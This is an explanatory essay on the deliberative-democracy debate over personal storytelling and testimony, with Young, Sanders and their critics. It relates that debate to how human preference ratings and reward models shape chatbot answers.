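# Personal storytelling as constructive dialogue: the deliberative-democracy debate and the rewarding of AI responses

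## What is the dispute, and what does it have to do with training AI?

Since the 1990s, political theorists have disagreed about whether personal stories improve public discussion or damage it. Jigsaw, a Google team that builds tools for online conversation, now counts personal stories as one sign of constructive talk when it scores comments. But *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scoring to answers from AI chat systems and found that people tended to give lower ratings to answers high in personal storytelling.

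Developers train chat systems on human ratings of this sort, so the systems may stop producing what raters mark down. (Jigsaw will close Perspective, the service behind the scores, on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the puzzle doesn't depend on that tool.) Jigsaw's list and the ratings don't outright contradict each other, because the list expresses a view about how people should talk to one another, while the ratings record what people liked in a machine's answer. Whether one has any bearing on the other depends on what stories contribute to a discussion, which political theorists were arguing about long before chatbots.

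### Deliberation and aggregation

Deliberation is discussion in which people affected by a decision exchange considerations, listen and may change their minds before deciding. Theories of deliberative democracy tie the legitimacy of laws to this kind of discussion. Under these theories, a law's supporters owe its opponents a public justification, even when the supporters are the majority.

Gutmann and Thompson's chapter *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, written soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is a standard statement of the theory. They trace the idea back to Athens, where Aristotle argued that ordinary citizens debating together could decide better than experts acting alone. For a long time afterwards, "deliberation" mostly meant talk among a select few, until writers such as John Dewey firmly linked it to democracy in the early twentieth century. Gutmann and Thompson give the German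 philosopher Jürgen Habermas most of the credit for the idea's modern revival.

Gutmann and Thompson list four features of deliberative democracy. The most important is that citizens and their representatives give reasons for the laws they would impose on one another, and these reasons should appeal to principles that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. The reasons must also be accessible to everyone they address, which rules out resting a case on divine revelation alone. Unlike a seminar or a talk show, the process aims at a decision that binds for some time, though the decision stays open to challenge. The Iraq debate was a poor example of deliberation, as they admit, but it shows why giving reasons matters. Because the Bush administration had publicly given weapons of mass destruction as a reason for war, its critics could later hold it to that reason.

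In the dispute about stories, reason-giving means justifying an opinion by showing that it follows from a more general principle or from evidence others can assess. A personal story fits this definition awkwardly. Almost anyone can understand it, so it passes one test of accessibility. But listeners usually can't check it, and a story alone doesn't state the principle that would justify basing a law for everybody on one person's experience. Gutmann and Thompson allow citizens to rely on experts whose evidence they can't assess, if the experts explain the basis of their conclusions and citizens have some independent ground for trust, such as a record of reliable judgments. A stranger speaking at a public meeting has no such record, but she may be the only person there who knows what it is like to live under the policy.

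The main alternative to deliberation is aggregation, which combines people's existing preferences into one result, as in a vote, without requiring discussion. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in *Introduction*, which opens an American Academy of Arts & Sciences collection, draw a similar contrast between deliberation and a competition-based democracy whose claims to represent the public many people no longer accept. Gutmann and Thompson distinguish two ways of aggregating: officials can hold a vote or survey, or they can put people's preferences through an analytic filter such as cost-benefit analysis. Either way, people don't have to defend their preferences. Aggregation produces a definite result by a fairly uncontroversial procedure, and nobody has to pass moral judgment on what other people want. But Gutmann and Thompson object that it also takes the existing distribution of power as its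 baseline and offers no process through which people might come to see that distribution differently.

Gutmann and Thompson's example comes from Oregon, where in the early 1990s a state commission had to decide which treatments to fund under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost-benefit calculation, and the resulting list put capping a tooth far above an appendectomy. The outcry was so great that no official could go on defending the list. The commission decided against the obvious alternative, a referendum, because it realised that opinion on such a complex question was unformed and would depend on the wording. Instead it held community meetings, revised its proposals, and went back for more reactions. Most observers thought the second list was an improvement, and when legislators saw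 which treatments the budget would cut, they found more money. The legislature still had to settle the remaining disagreement by a vote. Gutmann and Thompson concede that when deliberation doesn't produce consensus, it has no natural way of reaching a conclusion and has to rely on another procedure, such as a vote.

Gutmann and Thompson discuss the Oregon case for other purposes, but two of its details are relevant to personal stories. Participants in the meetings were asked to speak in the "first person plural", as members of a community with a shared stake in health care, whereas a personal story is told in the first person singular. The poor citizens whose treatment was at issue were also missing from the process, so participants had little chance of hearing from them what it is like to go without treatment.

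Gutmann and Thompson also acknowledge a recurring complaint that deliberative democracy excludes people through "informal norms defining what counts as proper deliberation". The dispute over stories starts from this complaint. If proper deliberation means giving reasons, and some people have more practice at this or get more credit for it, a rule that looks neutral will favour them. One proposed remedy is to allow stories and testimony. Opponents worry that a story can move listeners without giving them anything to test.

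### Four things that get called a story

The word "story" causes confusion here. Falk and Lapesa (2023), whose *StoryARG* collects experiences that people shared in online and face-to-face arguments, note that earlier researchers had studied much the same material under the names anecdote, testimony, experiential knowledge and personal story. At least four different uses of the word need to be separated.

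A personal story is an account of events in which the teller is the protagonist, presented as true and told to make a point. Falk and Lapesa give an example from an online consultation about peanuts on aircraft. A parent describes a flight on which an attendant insisted on serving peanuts although the family had warned of their allergies. The attendant informed the captain and took the peanuts back only after the two-year-old had begun to wheeze and the parents had given medicine. The parent's point is that airlines should not serve peanuts when an allergic passenger is on board.

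In the dispute about public discussion, testimony means a first-person report of experience, offered so that others will believe it or take it into account. Someone who writes "I have had a peanut allergy all my life, and I dread flying" has testified without telling a story. Falk and Lapesa label remarks like this "experiential knowledge", and they found more of them than of stories proper. Philosophers use "testimony" much more broadly. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines it as a speaker's assertion of a declarative sentence to a hearer or an audience, which would include a stranger's directions to the station. The current entry calls testimony an indispensable source of knowledge and adds that it is hard to specify how anyone learns from another person's say-so, a difficulty that applies to the narrower sense too.

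Other anecdotes are about someone else, such as a friend's flight or a family in the news. The teller may be sincere but has no special authority over what happened. Such accounts are common in some settings. Around three quarters of the experiences that Falk and Lapesa collected were first-hand. But some of their texts came from Europolis, a face-to-face discussion about immigration initiated by the European Union. There, 42% of the experiences were first-hand and 48% came from an outside perspective, where the speaker knew none of the people involved or the source was unclear. The researchers had picked texts that were likely to contain stories, so these figures don't measure how often people tell stories in general. They do suggest some caution about any finding on "storytelling" when it is unclear whose story was told.

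When a user asks a chatbot for fiction, such as a story about a dragon, nobody takes the story as evidence, and a reader who prefers one version to another is judging the writing. Arguments can also include invented cases ("imagine being a lonely child"), which Falk and Lapesa label separately as hypothetical.

The dispute centres on personal stories and testimony, because in both someone asks to be believed about their own life. A chatbot that writes "when my son was two" while giving advice appears to be telling a personal story, but it has no son, and the user didn't ask for fiction.

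### How a choice between two answers trains a chatbot

Developers can check an AI's answer to some requests, such as a sum, but there is no correct answer to check a poem against, or advice to someone recently bereaved. Nor is there one for whether such advice should contain a story. In these cases developers rely on what people prefer, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the subject, introduces the method with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most people would find it easier to pick the better poem than to write it.

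Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether airlines should stop serving peanuts, and it produces two answers. Answer A discusses the severity of allergic reactions and the cost of a ban. Answer B makes the same points but opens with a story about a flight on which "my son" began to wheeze. A human rater picks A, and the developer stores the question, both answers and the choice. Preference data consists of records like this one, showing which of several answers a person chose or scored higher.

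Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed data from a real exercise of this type, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues ran in late 2023 and reported in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). About 1,400 people from some 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the answers. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later set of experiments built on the same data, describes the procedure. Each participant typed an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which the participant could not see. The conversation then continued with the model whose reply was rated highest.

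Much of this detail usually disappears before training. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce ratings and graded comparisons to pairs, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels are then the same whether a reply that scored 90 beat one that scored 88 or one that scored 10. "Chosen" also means only that the answer was better than the alternative shown, and both may have been bad.

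The next step turns these choices into scores. A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give any answer a single score. It is usually a language model itself, altered so that it puts out a number instead of text. Its training relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. If A leads by 1 point, A's chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3. A developer can therefore interpret a score only by comparing it with another.

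During training, the reward model scores both answers in each stored pair, and the formula converts the gap between the scores into a probability for the choice the rater made. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that probability a little higher. After enough pairs, the scores reflect patterns in what raters pick. If raters chose the version without a story 73% of the time, and the two versions were otherwise alike, the best-fitting scores would put the story version 1 point behind, without any developer having to write a rule about stories.

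Finally, developers train the language model itself. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely in future. The raters are no longer involved at this stage, and the reward model scores answers that none of them saw. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown.

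The single score is the weak point because it combines so many things. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. The rater who rejected answer B may have objected to a machine inventing a son, found the opening too long, or disliked anecdotes from anyone. The stored pair records only that B lost, and training will discourage whatever features B had.

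A deliberative democrat would call this arrangement aggregation, because it combines the raters' existing preferences into one number and nobody has to justify those preferences to anyone else. It is therefore doubtful whether a standard drawn from theories of deliberation applies here. The answer depends first on whether personal stories and testimony help people discuss public matters, and on what reward models learn about stories from the people who rate answers. Only then is it worth asking whether developers should reward a chatbot for telling stories on the grounds that stories are good for citizens.

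## Why do some theorists want stories and testimony in public discussion?

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) made the best-known case for admitting stories to public discussion, first in the essay *Communication and the Other* (1996) and then in her book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). Like Gutmann and Thompson, she preferred deliberation to aggregation, and she thought a decision was legitimate only to the extent that the people it affected had taken part and had some chance of influencing the result. But she complained that deliberative democrats recognised too few ways of taking part. Lynn Sanders, a political scientist, published a harsher critique in 1997. Later writers often cite the two together, although they disagree on a fairly basic point.

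### Attending without being heard

Young used the term external exclusion for cases where people never get into the discussion, perhaps because nobody invites them or they can't afford the day off work. Deliberative democrats had worried about this from the start. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, credits Young with noticing a problem they had missed, which she called internal exclusion. This happens when people join the discussion and speak, but listeners give their words little weight because of how they talk. Organisers can reduce external exclusion by paying travel costs, but internal exclusion is harder to deal with because it can happen without anybody breaking a rule or noticing.

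Young traced the problem to the idea that a proper contribution is an argument, in the narrow sense of a chain of reasoning from premises to a conclusion. Listeners who hold this idea also expect the speaker to be calm, articulate and orderly. People learn to talk like this largely through education, so these expectations favour those who already have advantages. Young also said that white middle-class men in the United States speak in a more controlled way, while women and ethnic minorities use more emotion, figures of speech and gesture. That is a sweeping generalisation, and her argument doesn't really need it, so long as listeners treat a polished delivery as evidence of good reasons.

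*論審議的多元溝通模式* (roughly, "On multiple modes of communication in deliberation"), by the Taiwanese philosopher Wu Tse-Mei (吳, 2022), describes the head of a kindergarten in Taichung who fought its demolition under a redevelopment scheme. He posted repeatedly online, threw paint at city hall and injured himself outside the presidential office. One critic complained that his writing was all emotion and no evidence, and asked whether rational discussion was really so difficult. Tactics like his would put off many listeners, and perhaps they should, but there were good reasons to examine the scheme closely. In 2021 a court sentenced the chairman of the development company to five and a half years in prison, in a case about sham landowners and false compensation claims.

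Young's remedy was to let three other forms of communication count alongside argument: greeting, rhetoric and narrative. She called the wider ideal communicative democracy.

Greeting means the small acts with which people acknowledge one another before discussing an issue, such as shaking hands or using someone's name. Chambers admits to having wondered what this had to do with democracy. Young's example of its absence was the American debate on welfare reform between 1992 and 1996. The reform affected low-income single mothers more directly than anyone, yet many speakers referred to them only in the third person, as a problem whose behaviour policy had to change, which made it hard to have a discussion with them.

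Rhetoric means the tone, imagery and humour with which speakers fit a message to an audience. Philosophers have distrusted it since Plato, who thought political rhetoric was mostly flattery. Young replied that a cool, detached manner is also a style, and that people can use it to pass off their own interests as neutral. She also argued that speakers who adapt to an audience have to pay attention to its needs and fears, which a detached speaker may never do. Chambers thinks this argument has influenced deliberative theory more than anything else Young said about rhetoric.

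### What Young thought stories could do

Young used "narrative" mainly to mean stories that describe, explain or justify something to others in a continuing discussion. She thought these stories served several purposes.

A story can identify a wrong that has no accepted name. An argument needs terms that both sides recognise, so someone who has suffered a wrong without a name cannot state it as a premise. Young took this idea from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, and her example was sexual harassment. According to Blakemore's article for the History channel, Carmita Wood, an administrator in Cornell University's physics department, told Lin Farley in 1975 that her boss had been kissing and groping her for years. Wood had left the job and applied for unemployment benefit. When she had to explain why she had quit, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and officials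 turned her down. Farley belonged to a women's discussion group, and when Wood told her story there, every other member had a similar one. When they needed a term to advertise a public meeting, they settled on "sexual harassment".

Someone in Wood's position can now argue that they were sexually harassed, that nobody should have to put up with that at work, and that they therefore had good cause to leave. The stories had to come first because the concept of sexual harassment came out of them. They also needed the right audience, because women who recognised Wood's story from their own lives could understand it before there was any term that a benefits office would have accepted.

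Stories can also show outsiders why something matters. Young thought values are usually harder to justify by argument than rules, and that people come to understand a value through the history of those who hold it. An indigenous group may struggle to give a general argument for its right to hunt in a particular way, but its myths and history can explain what the practice means. 吳 applies this to a hunter from the Bunun, one of Taiwan's indigenous peoples, who was sentenced to three and a half years for using an illegal gun and killing protected animals. He had been hunting to feed his mother. He and others told their stories publicly so that outsiders might see the hunt as part of a way of life. In May 2021 Taiwan's constitutional court left the main restrictions standing, and less than two weeks later the president pardoned him. Understanding why hunting matters to someone doesn't settle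 what the law on protected species should be, and Young's argument doesn't require it to.

Stories can also correct stereotypes. People come to a discussion with assumptions about those they don't know, and it is hard to argue someone out of an assumption they haven't noticed. In the 1996 essay, Young imagined wheelchair users asking a university for resources and telling stories about the obstacles they met there. She wrote that listeners who can walk would learn, among other things, that they can't share the experience. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the third chapter of her book, Young adds an example from the philosopher Susan Wendell. When people with disabilities describe how buildings and jobs are designed for people with certain abilities, others start to see that limitations they had attributed to a person's body are partly due to surroundings, such as stairs. Young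 conceded that stories can reinforce stereotypes too.

Young's most ambitious claim is that stories let people in different social positions pool what they know. She lists five kinds of such knowledge. People understand their own position and how it relates to others. They have a rough map of the other positions, a view of the society's history, and an idea of how the whole society works, especially as it affects them. They also know their physical surroundings from where they live and work. A transport planner knows how many passengers a night bus carries, but probably not what a cleaner does when it doesn't come. Anyone predicting a policy's effects needs both kinds of knowledge.

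A single story adds little to this stock, and Young's account of social structure explains why. She borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage. If you look at one wire at a time, you can't see why the bird doesn't fly away. Similarly, one woman's move to part-time work looks like her own choice if you consider it alone. It starts to look like part of a pattern that nobody planned when you compare it with other women's lives and with the facts about wages, childcare and the hours that good jobs require. On this account, a personal story suggests what to investigate, and most of the knowledge comes from comparing it with other evidence.

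Young disagreed with some feminist theorists who called disadvantaged people "epistemically privileged", meaning that they see the truth more clearly. She thought that disadvantaged people can also exaggerate, misunderstand causes and blame the wrong people. Powerful people have a special problem because they can present their own outlook as common sense without anyone contradicting them. Young's remedy for both groups was to make them answer to people who see things from a different social position.

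### Stories and appeals to justice

Young expected participants to do more than speak sincerely. They have to keep an open mind, treat each other with respect and try to persuade the others that their proposals are just. Saying "I want this" gives nobody else a reason to agree, so speakers who must answer to people with different needs have to explain why their proposal is fair. Young thought this pressure was one of the main benefits of including different groups, because it turns self-interested demands into appeals to justice. A just proposal needn't serve an interest that everyone shares, since it may require privileged people to give something up.

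A story is therefore usually only part of a case. The parent whose child reacted to peanuts on a flight can show that a crew might serve peanuts even after a warning. To conclude that airlines should stop serving them, the parent also needs a premise about what airlines owe passengers with allergies and how much inconvenience other passengers should accept. In Young's view, narrative can supply some premises of a larger argument and help people who start from very different positions find premises they share. She wanted to add to argument and said plainly that she didn't want to replace it.

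Some of Young's critics thought that group-based claims would destroy public discussion. The political theorist Jean Elshtain feared a politics in which black and white citizens each assume that the other can't possibly understand, leaving only a struggle for power. Young accepted that some activists wrongly talk as though everyone in a group had the same identity. But she believed Elshtain offered a false choice between selfish interest groups and citizens who set their differences aside. People who bring a grievance to the public, and are prepared to justify it, already treat the rest of the public as worth persuading. To do that, they need to recognise that their lives affect one another and to settle their conflicts peacefully by procedures they all accept, but they don't need a common good.

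Young admitted that stories can be false, misleading or manipulative. So can statistics, she replied, and the cure in both cases is more questioning. (Critics such as John Dryzek and David Miller answer that even a true story can't by itself tell a whole public what to do.)

### Sanders and the case for testimony

Sanders (1997) argues in *Against Deliberation* that citizens don't start out equally able to make others listen. Listeners treat some people's remarks as reasons almost automatically, while other people struggle to be heard, and the difference follows race, sex and class. Sanders calls this advantage "epistemological authority".

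Even on juries, where people must discuss a single question face to face and have equal votes, the research that Sanders used found unequal participation. According to 吳's summary of that research, two thirds of the jurors studied were women, but nearly nine in ten forepersons were men. Men also talked more, and jurors tended to find the most talkative people the most persuasive. In American classrooms, white male pupils usually dominated the work of racially mixed groups.

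These findings show that people can have unequal standing even when they have equal formal rights. They are weaker evidence that argument causes this inequality. A jury can pass over a woman for foreperson before she has argued or told a story, and jurors who discount her reasoning may well discount her testimony too.

Some later evidence is also more favorable to deliberation. 吳 cites a study by Lin Guoming of six citizen conferences in Taiwan, where women and less educated participants did no worse than others at giving reasons or getting their views into the conclusions. Women did better at getting their views included. Gender and education still affected how long people spoke. The conferences also had briefing materials, experts, and moderators who balanced the discussion. Good design can apparently reduce internal exclusion, but most public argument happens without a moderator.

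Sanders drew a more radical conclusion than Young. She argued that deliberation among unequal citizens may entrench their inequality, and that it can't by itself create the commitment to equality that would prevent this. She therefore proposed testimony as a different model. It doesn't begin with a search for what everyone has in common, and nobody has to expect it to end in a solution.

The search for common ground can work against a minority. If most people in the room have never had a certain problem, a discussion of shared concerns will tend to pass over it. A person giving testimony doesn't first have to show that others share her concern.

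Young and Sanders want stories for different purposes. Young wants to improve deliberation, and keeps persuasion and appeals to justice at the centre of it. Sanders doubts that deliberation should be the ideal, at least while citizens are so unequal. Their views overlap, since Sanders allowed argument a place in democratic politics alongside testimony, and Young agreed that discussion needn't aim at a common good. But they would differ over a story that people hear with respect and never connect to a proposal. For Sanders, the hearing is already worthwhile because it adds a missing voice to the public record. Young would think it was only part of the work, and that participants still had to connect the story to a proposal.

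Under Sanders's model, a city still has to pass a budget after everyone has testified. Presumably it holds a vote, but it isn't clear what would make the voters take notice of the testimony. Young at least tries to solve this problem by insisting that people answer one another's claims.

### The Losheng sanatorium

Taiwan's Japanese colonial government built the Losheng sanatorium to confine people with Hansen's disease, or leprosy. In 1993 the metro authority chose the site for a train depot, and in 1994 officials decided to build a new medical building and move the residents into it. Many refused to go and formed an association to save the sanatorium. They wanted the government to restore the old grounds and let them stay, with proper care.

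The authorities invited residents' representatives to official meetings and gave them the chance to speak. According to 吳, however, most of these elderly people didn't present their demands as structured arguments. The public showed little concern for their needs, and the residents had no effective influence on the official plans. Demolition crews pulled down some of the buildings in 2007 and 2008, and work on the depot began.

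A discussion of general reasons might go wrong in this case. To anyone who doesn't know the history, a new medical building sounds like a generous offer. The residents objected because the state had once forced patients to live at Losheng, they had made a life there, and now officials were telling them to move. One could turn this into a principle, perhaps that a government that has confined people owes them a say over where they live afterwards, but it would be hard to see why the principle was relevant without knowing what had happened to the residents.

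Oral historians later interviewed the residents about their lives, their memories of Losheng and the housing they needed, and published the accounts in 2011. Young supporters and the residents' association also organised talks and visits. In 2014 the government listed Losheng as a historic site, and in 2017 it decided to restore buildings there and create a national park devoted to Hansen's disease and human rights.

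吳 attributes the residents' failure at the meetings to how they spoke. That may be part of the explanation, but officials had settled on the site and the rehousing plan early on, and a metro depot is hard to move, so more articulate residents might have lost as well. It is also unclear how much the published stories contributed to the later change of policy, because the residents were also protesting in the streets. The case is better evidence for the more modest claim that people can attend a meeting and speak at it but still have very little influence.

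The residents also needed help to reach a wider public. 吳 suggests that skilled interviewers can organise a rambling account and pass its main points on to officials. But whoever turns a life story into a list of demands can easily lose what the teller cared about most, so 吳 endorses André Bächtiger and John Parkinson's proposal that the original speakers should check and approve the summary.

### What these arguments take for granted

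Young and Sanders both have in mind a speaker with a particular position in society. Her story is informative because she has lived with the consequences of a position her listeners haven't occupied. An invented story might move people just as much, and might resemble many real lives, but it wouldn't add anyone's experience to the stock of knowledge that Young describes.

These theorists also assume that people may ignore the speaker. Much of their case for stories is about fairness, and that part is weaker when the speaker already has everyone's attention. A government minister who opens a speech with a childhood anecdote doesn't face internal exclusion. A rule against anecdotes wouldn't silence the minister, though the anecdote may still tell the audience something useful.

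The listeners Young has in mind belong to the same polity as the speaker and share some power over the decision, so it matters whether they understand her. Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, are doubtful about how often people listen. Attention is scarce, and people stop listening when a speaker bores or offends them. They also begin to interpret her from her skin, age and clothes before she speaks. In one of Lupia and Norton's examples, a white woman worries so much about how she appears to a black woman that she fails to hear what the black woman is saying. Telling a personal story doesn't protect a speaker from this, and it could make things worse if the audience hears her only as a representative of her group.

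Nobody could tell from a story's text alone whether these conditions hold, because none of them is about wording. The Losheng residents could have given the same account to metro officials and to the visitors at their talks, who came to listen but had no direct say over the depot.

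## What do critics say a story cannot do, and how are they answered?

Young's and Sanders's critics thought the two expected too much from stories, though few wanted to stop people from telling them in public. An invented case makes their objections easier to follow.

A council plans to cut the last two evening buses on route 14 and holds a public meeting about it. A woman says she cleans offices until half past nine and can't drive. One night last winter the bus didn't come, so she walked home for an hour along a road with no pavement. A van's wing mirror hit her arm, and she lost three weeks' pay. She says that if the late buses go, she will have to walk that road every night.

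### How typical is one story?

The British political theorist David Miller defended deliberation against critics like Young and Sanders in *Is Deliberative Democracy Unfair to Disadvantaged Groups?* (2002). One of his objections is that listeners can't tell how representative a story is. The councillors don't know from the cleaner's account whether she is one of three people who depend on the late bus or one of three hundred.

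Some arithmetic shows how little they can infer. Suppose 400 people use the late buses, and anyone who has had a night like hers comes to the meeting to describe it. If each passenger independently had a 1 in 100 chance of such a night, the chance that the councillors would hear at least one story would be 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. If the chance for each passenger were 1 in 5, they would be practically certain to hear one. A single story is therefore almost equally likely in both cases, and it barely helps the councillors to distinguish a rare misfortune from a common one. (The number of stories would tell them more, if they could trust that everyone had turned up.)

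Young's answer was to compare many accounts with one another and with other evidence. This is a good answer, but someone has to compare them, and passengers who volunteer their stories aren't a random sample.

Another reply is that a story doesn't always need to be typical. If an official report claims that everyone on the late buses has another safe way home, one true story of a rider who doesn't is enough to refute it. A harm can also be serious enough to matter even if few people suffer it. Gutmann and Thompson write in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that Oregon's first list of treatments ranked some life-threatening conditions low because they were relatively expensive to treat or affected relatively few people. Most citizens thought the rankings were wrong, and knowing how rare each condition was would hardly have changed their minds.

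These replies work when the question is whether something happens or how bad it is. They don't help much if the council can afford to keep only one late service and must choose between route 14 and route 9, whose passengers didn't come to the meeting. The council then needs numbers, and it would do better to survey passengers on both routes than to listen to more volunteers.

### From an experience to a policy

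Miller also objected that no policy follows from an experience alone. The cleaner wants the council to keep the buses, but her story would equally support building a pavement, paying for a shared taxi, or asking her employer to let her start and finish earlier.

One reply is that no policy follows from a passenger count either. "Eleven people a night use this bus" is a reason to cut the service only if you add a premise about how much the council should spend per passenger. This is true, but it shows only that statistics are incomplete too.

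Engelken-Jorge offers a more ambitious reply in *Narrative Deliberation* (2016), arguing that people can't properly debate some subjects without storytelling, including collective identities and whether moral values are valid. The paper contrasts this strong view of narrative with a weak one, which recent deliberative theorists tend to hold, that storytelling is just one rhetorical device among others. Engelken-Jorge concludes that any ideal of public deliberation should include storytelling.

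If this is right, people may need stories to argue for the premise that Miller finds missing. Suppose an older resident explains that the town began running late buses for mill workers and kept them through years when it could barely afford them. This history is also part of an argument about what the town owes people who work at night. Still, the strong view seems less plausible for other values, since nobody needs a story to argue that a council shouldn't expose people to avoidable danger on the roads. Even when a story helps establish a value, the council still has to compare the cost of the bus with the cost of the taxi.

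Hawkins (2011), in a thesis on Young's proposal, asks whether giving narrative a significant role would mean abandoning the search for reasonable resolutions of value conflicts. It wouldn't have to, if people go on to ask what follows from the stories they hear. Young expected this, so Miller's objection only slightly weakens her position. The objection is a bigger problem for Sanders, who didn't require testimony to lead to any proposal.

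Miller's point is also consistent with using stories to rule policies out. If the council offers a replacement taxi service that stops at nine, the cleaner's story is enough to show that the service wouldn't help her.

### Stories that misfire

Miller and John Dryzek, an Australian-based theorist of deliberative democracy, also worried that a badly told story can widen the distance between teller and audience. If the cleaner is nervous and keeps losing track of what she is saying, councillors who began with some sympathy may end up with less. Dryzek pointed out in *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000) that people differ in their ability to tell stories, so storytelling can produce its own hierarchy. This is awkward for Young and Sanders, who recommended stories partly because skill in argument is so unequal.

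A story told too well can also do harm, because listeners may want revenge. Dryzek's later article *Deliberative Democracy in Divided Societies* (2005) gives the example of rape and murder in a Bosnian village. Describing these events as the guilt of one ethnic group and the innocence of another encourages revenge, while describing them as a violation of principles that protect everybody at least makes reconciliation conceivable.

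One answer is that presenting facts can also start quarrels. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Can We Talk* that toxic political talk makes identity groups compete for esteem. People then hear any concern from another group as an attack on their own group's standing, and resist considering the facts to avoid shame and blame. A table of bus subsidies by neighbourhood could start such a quarrel without anyone telling a story, though this doesn't show that stories are any safer.

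Other writers put more of the responsibility on the audience. In *Don't cut off difference to spite deliberation*, Scudder (2015) argues that deliberative theorists, including Young, have tended to assume that citizens will be open to one another. Giving more people a chance to speak doesn't ensure that anyone takes in what they say. Listeners also need some humility and generosity, which Scudder calls "dialogical openness". In *Epistemic Injustice in Deliberative Mini Publics*, Schmidt (2024) describes the same failure in mini-publics, small groups of citizens brought together to discuss an issue. Young called this failure internal exclusion.

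This account convincingly explains why a clumsy story fails when a cleaner tells it but might succeed if a popular local doctor told it. It is less useful as a remedy, because Scudder leaves the sources of this openness to future work and a council can't order its members to be generous. A chair can help with badly told stories in a more modest way, such as by asking a speaker who has lost her thread what happened next. The danger of revenge is harder to deal with, because it comes from people who already tell stories very well.

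### Sympathy without change

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Gutmann and Thompson objected that testimony leaves the status quo intact if it doesn't appeal to shared principles. The councillors can thank the cleaner, sympathize about her arm, and still cut the bus without contradicting themselves, because she didn't connect her experience to anything they were committed to. If she had reminded them of the council's promise that everyone who works in the town can get home safely, they would have to keep the bus, find a substitute or explain why the promise doesn't apply.

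A defender of Sanders could ask who shares these principles, since the ones everybody already accepts are likely to suit people who do well under existing arrangements. Young had a related complaint about the ideal of a common good, which many deliberative democrats take to require citizens to set aside their particular loyalties and affiliations.

The Oregon case gives this reply some support. Some participants realised that it was unfair to ration treatment only for the poor. Gutmann and Thompson write in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that to say so, these participants had to rely, if only tacitly, on an idea of justice that some people rejected. They also had to ask for a bigger budget, which wasn't on the agreed agenda of the meetings, and the legislature eventually found the money. So they needed a principle, but not one that everyone shared at the start.

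In *Carol Moseley-Braun's day to talk about race*, Butler examines two interventions that Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only black US senator, made on one day in July 1993. The press treated one as a failure and the other as a major success. In the Judiciary Committee, she objected to a colleague's discussion of *Dred Scott*, the nineteenth-century ruling that denied citizenship to black Americans. Later, on the Senate floor, she opposed renewing a patent on the emblem of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which included a Confederate flag. After losing a test vote 52 to 48, she spoke with great feeling about what the flag meant to her and other descendants of slaves, and threatened to hold the floor until the Senate changed its mind. The Senate then reversed itself by 75 to 25.

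The same person spoke about race on both occasions, so her identity can't explain the different results. On the floor she combined her testimony with the principle that the Senate shouldn't give official approval to a symbol of slavery. She also had a specific vote to win, and she could hold up business, which the cleaner can't. The episode fits Gutmann and Thompson's claim that testimony needs a principle, but it can't show how much the principle contributed and how much the threat did.

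Their objection is persuasive if the aim of testimony is to change a decision, but testimony that changes nothing at the time may still matter later. Gutmann and Thompson themselves insist that decisions should stay open to challenge. If the council cuts the bus and a van injures another passenger on the same road, the councillors can't claim they weren't warned.

### Reasons that an institution can publish

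Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher influenced by Habermas, answered Young in *Toward a Deliberative Model of Democratic Legitimacy* (1996). Benhabib accepted that greeting, storytelling and rhetoric have a place in informal, everyday communication, but denied that they could become the public language of legislatures and other institutions. Laws apply to whole classes of people, most of whom weren't present when the laws were debated, so institutions have to justify them with general reasons that the public can recognise. Benhabib thought that decisions would otherwise become arbitrary, because some people won't understand a given story, and rhetoric can move an audience without anyone having to explain why it should act one way rather than another.

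Suppose the minutes record that the council kept route 14 because a cleaner's account moved its members, and cut route 9 instead. Passengers on route 9 would have very little to dispute, because they can't show that the account was false and don't know what they would have to prove to get the same treatment. If the minutes instead record that the council keeps late buses wherever workers have no other safe way home, the passengers can show that workers on route 9 have no other safe way home either.

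Stories can be hard to contest in person, too. You can question someone's figures without much offence, but if you question her account of her own injury you seem to be calling her a liar. (Whether people in fact challenge one another's stories is an empirical matter, and the sociologists Francesca Polletta and John Lee studied it a few years later.)

The way courts work suggests a reply to both points. A witness tells the court what happened to her, a lawyer is expected to question her account, and the judge then gives reasons that refer to general rules. Courts have plenty of faults, but they show that an institution can listen to stories without giving them as the reasons for its decisions.

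The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar limit, but on religious and philosophical doctrines rather than stories. He thought citizens discussing basic justice or constitutional essentials should be able to justify their positions with political values that others can share. Scudder explains that Rawls applied this limit only to the formal political forum. In what Rawls called the background culture, which includes churches and the media, people may argue from whatever they believe.

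Scudder thinks Rawls separated the background culture too sharply from binding decisions. People form opinions in informal discussion that later shape those decisions, so the discussion is not as harmless as it looks. Stories raise the same problem. If an unusual story has convinced most of the town before the meeting begins, the council may then look for general reasons to justify what it was going to do anyway.

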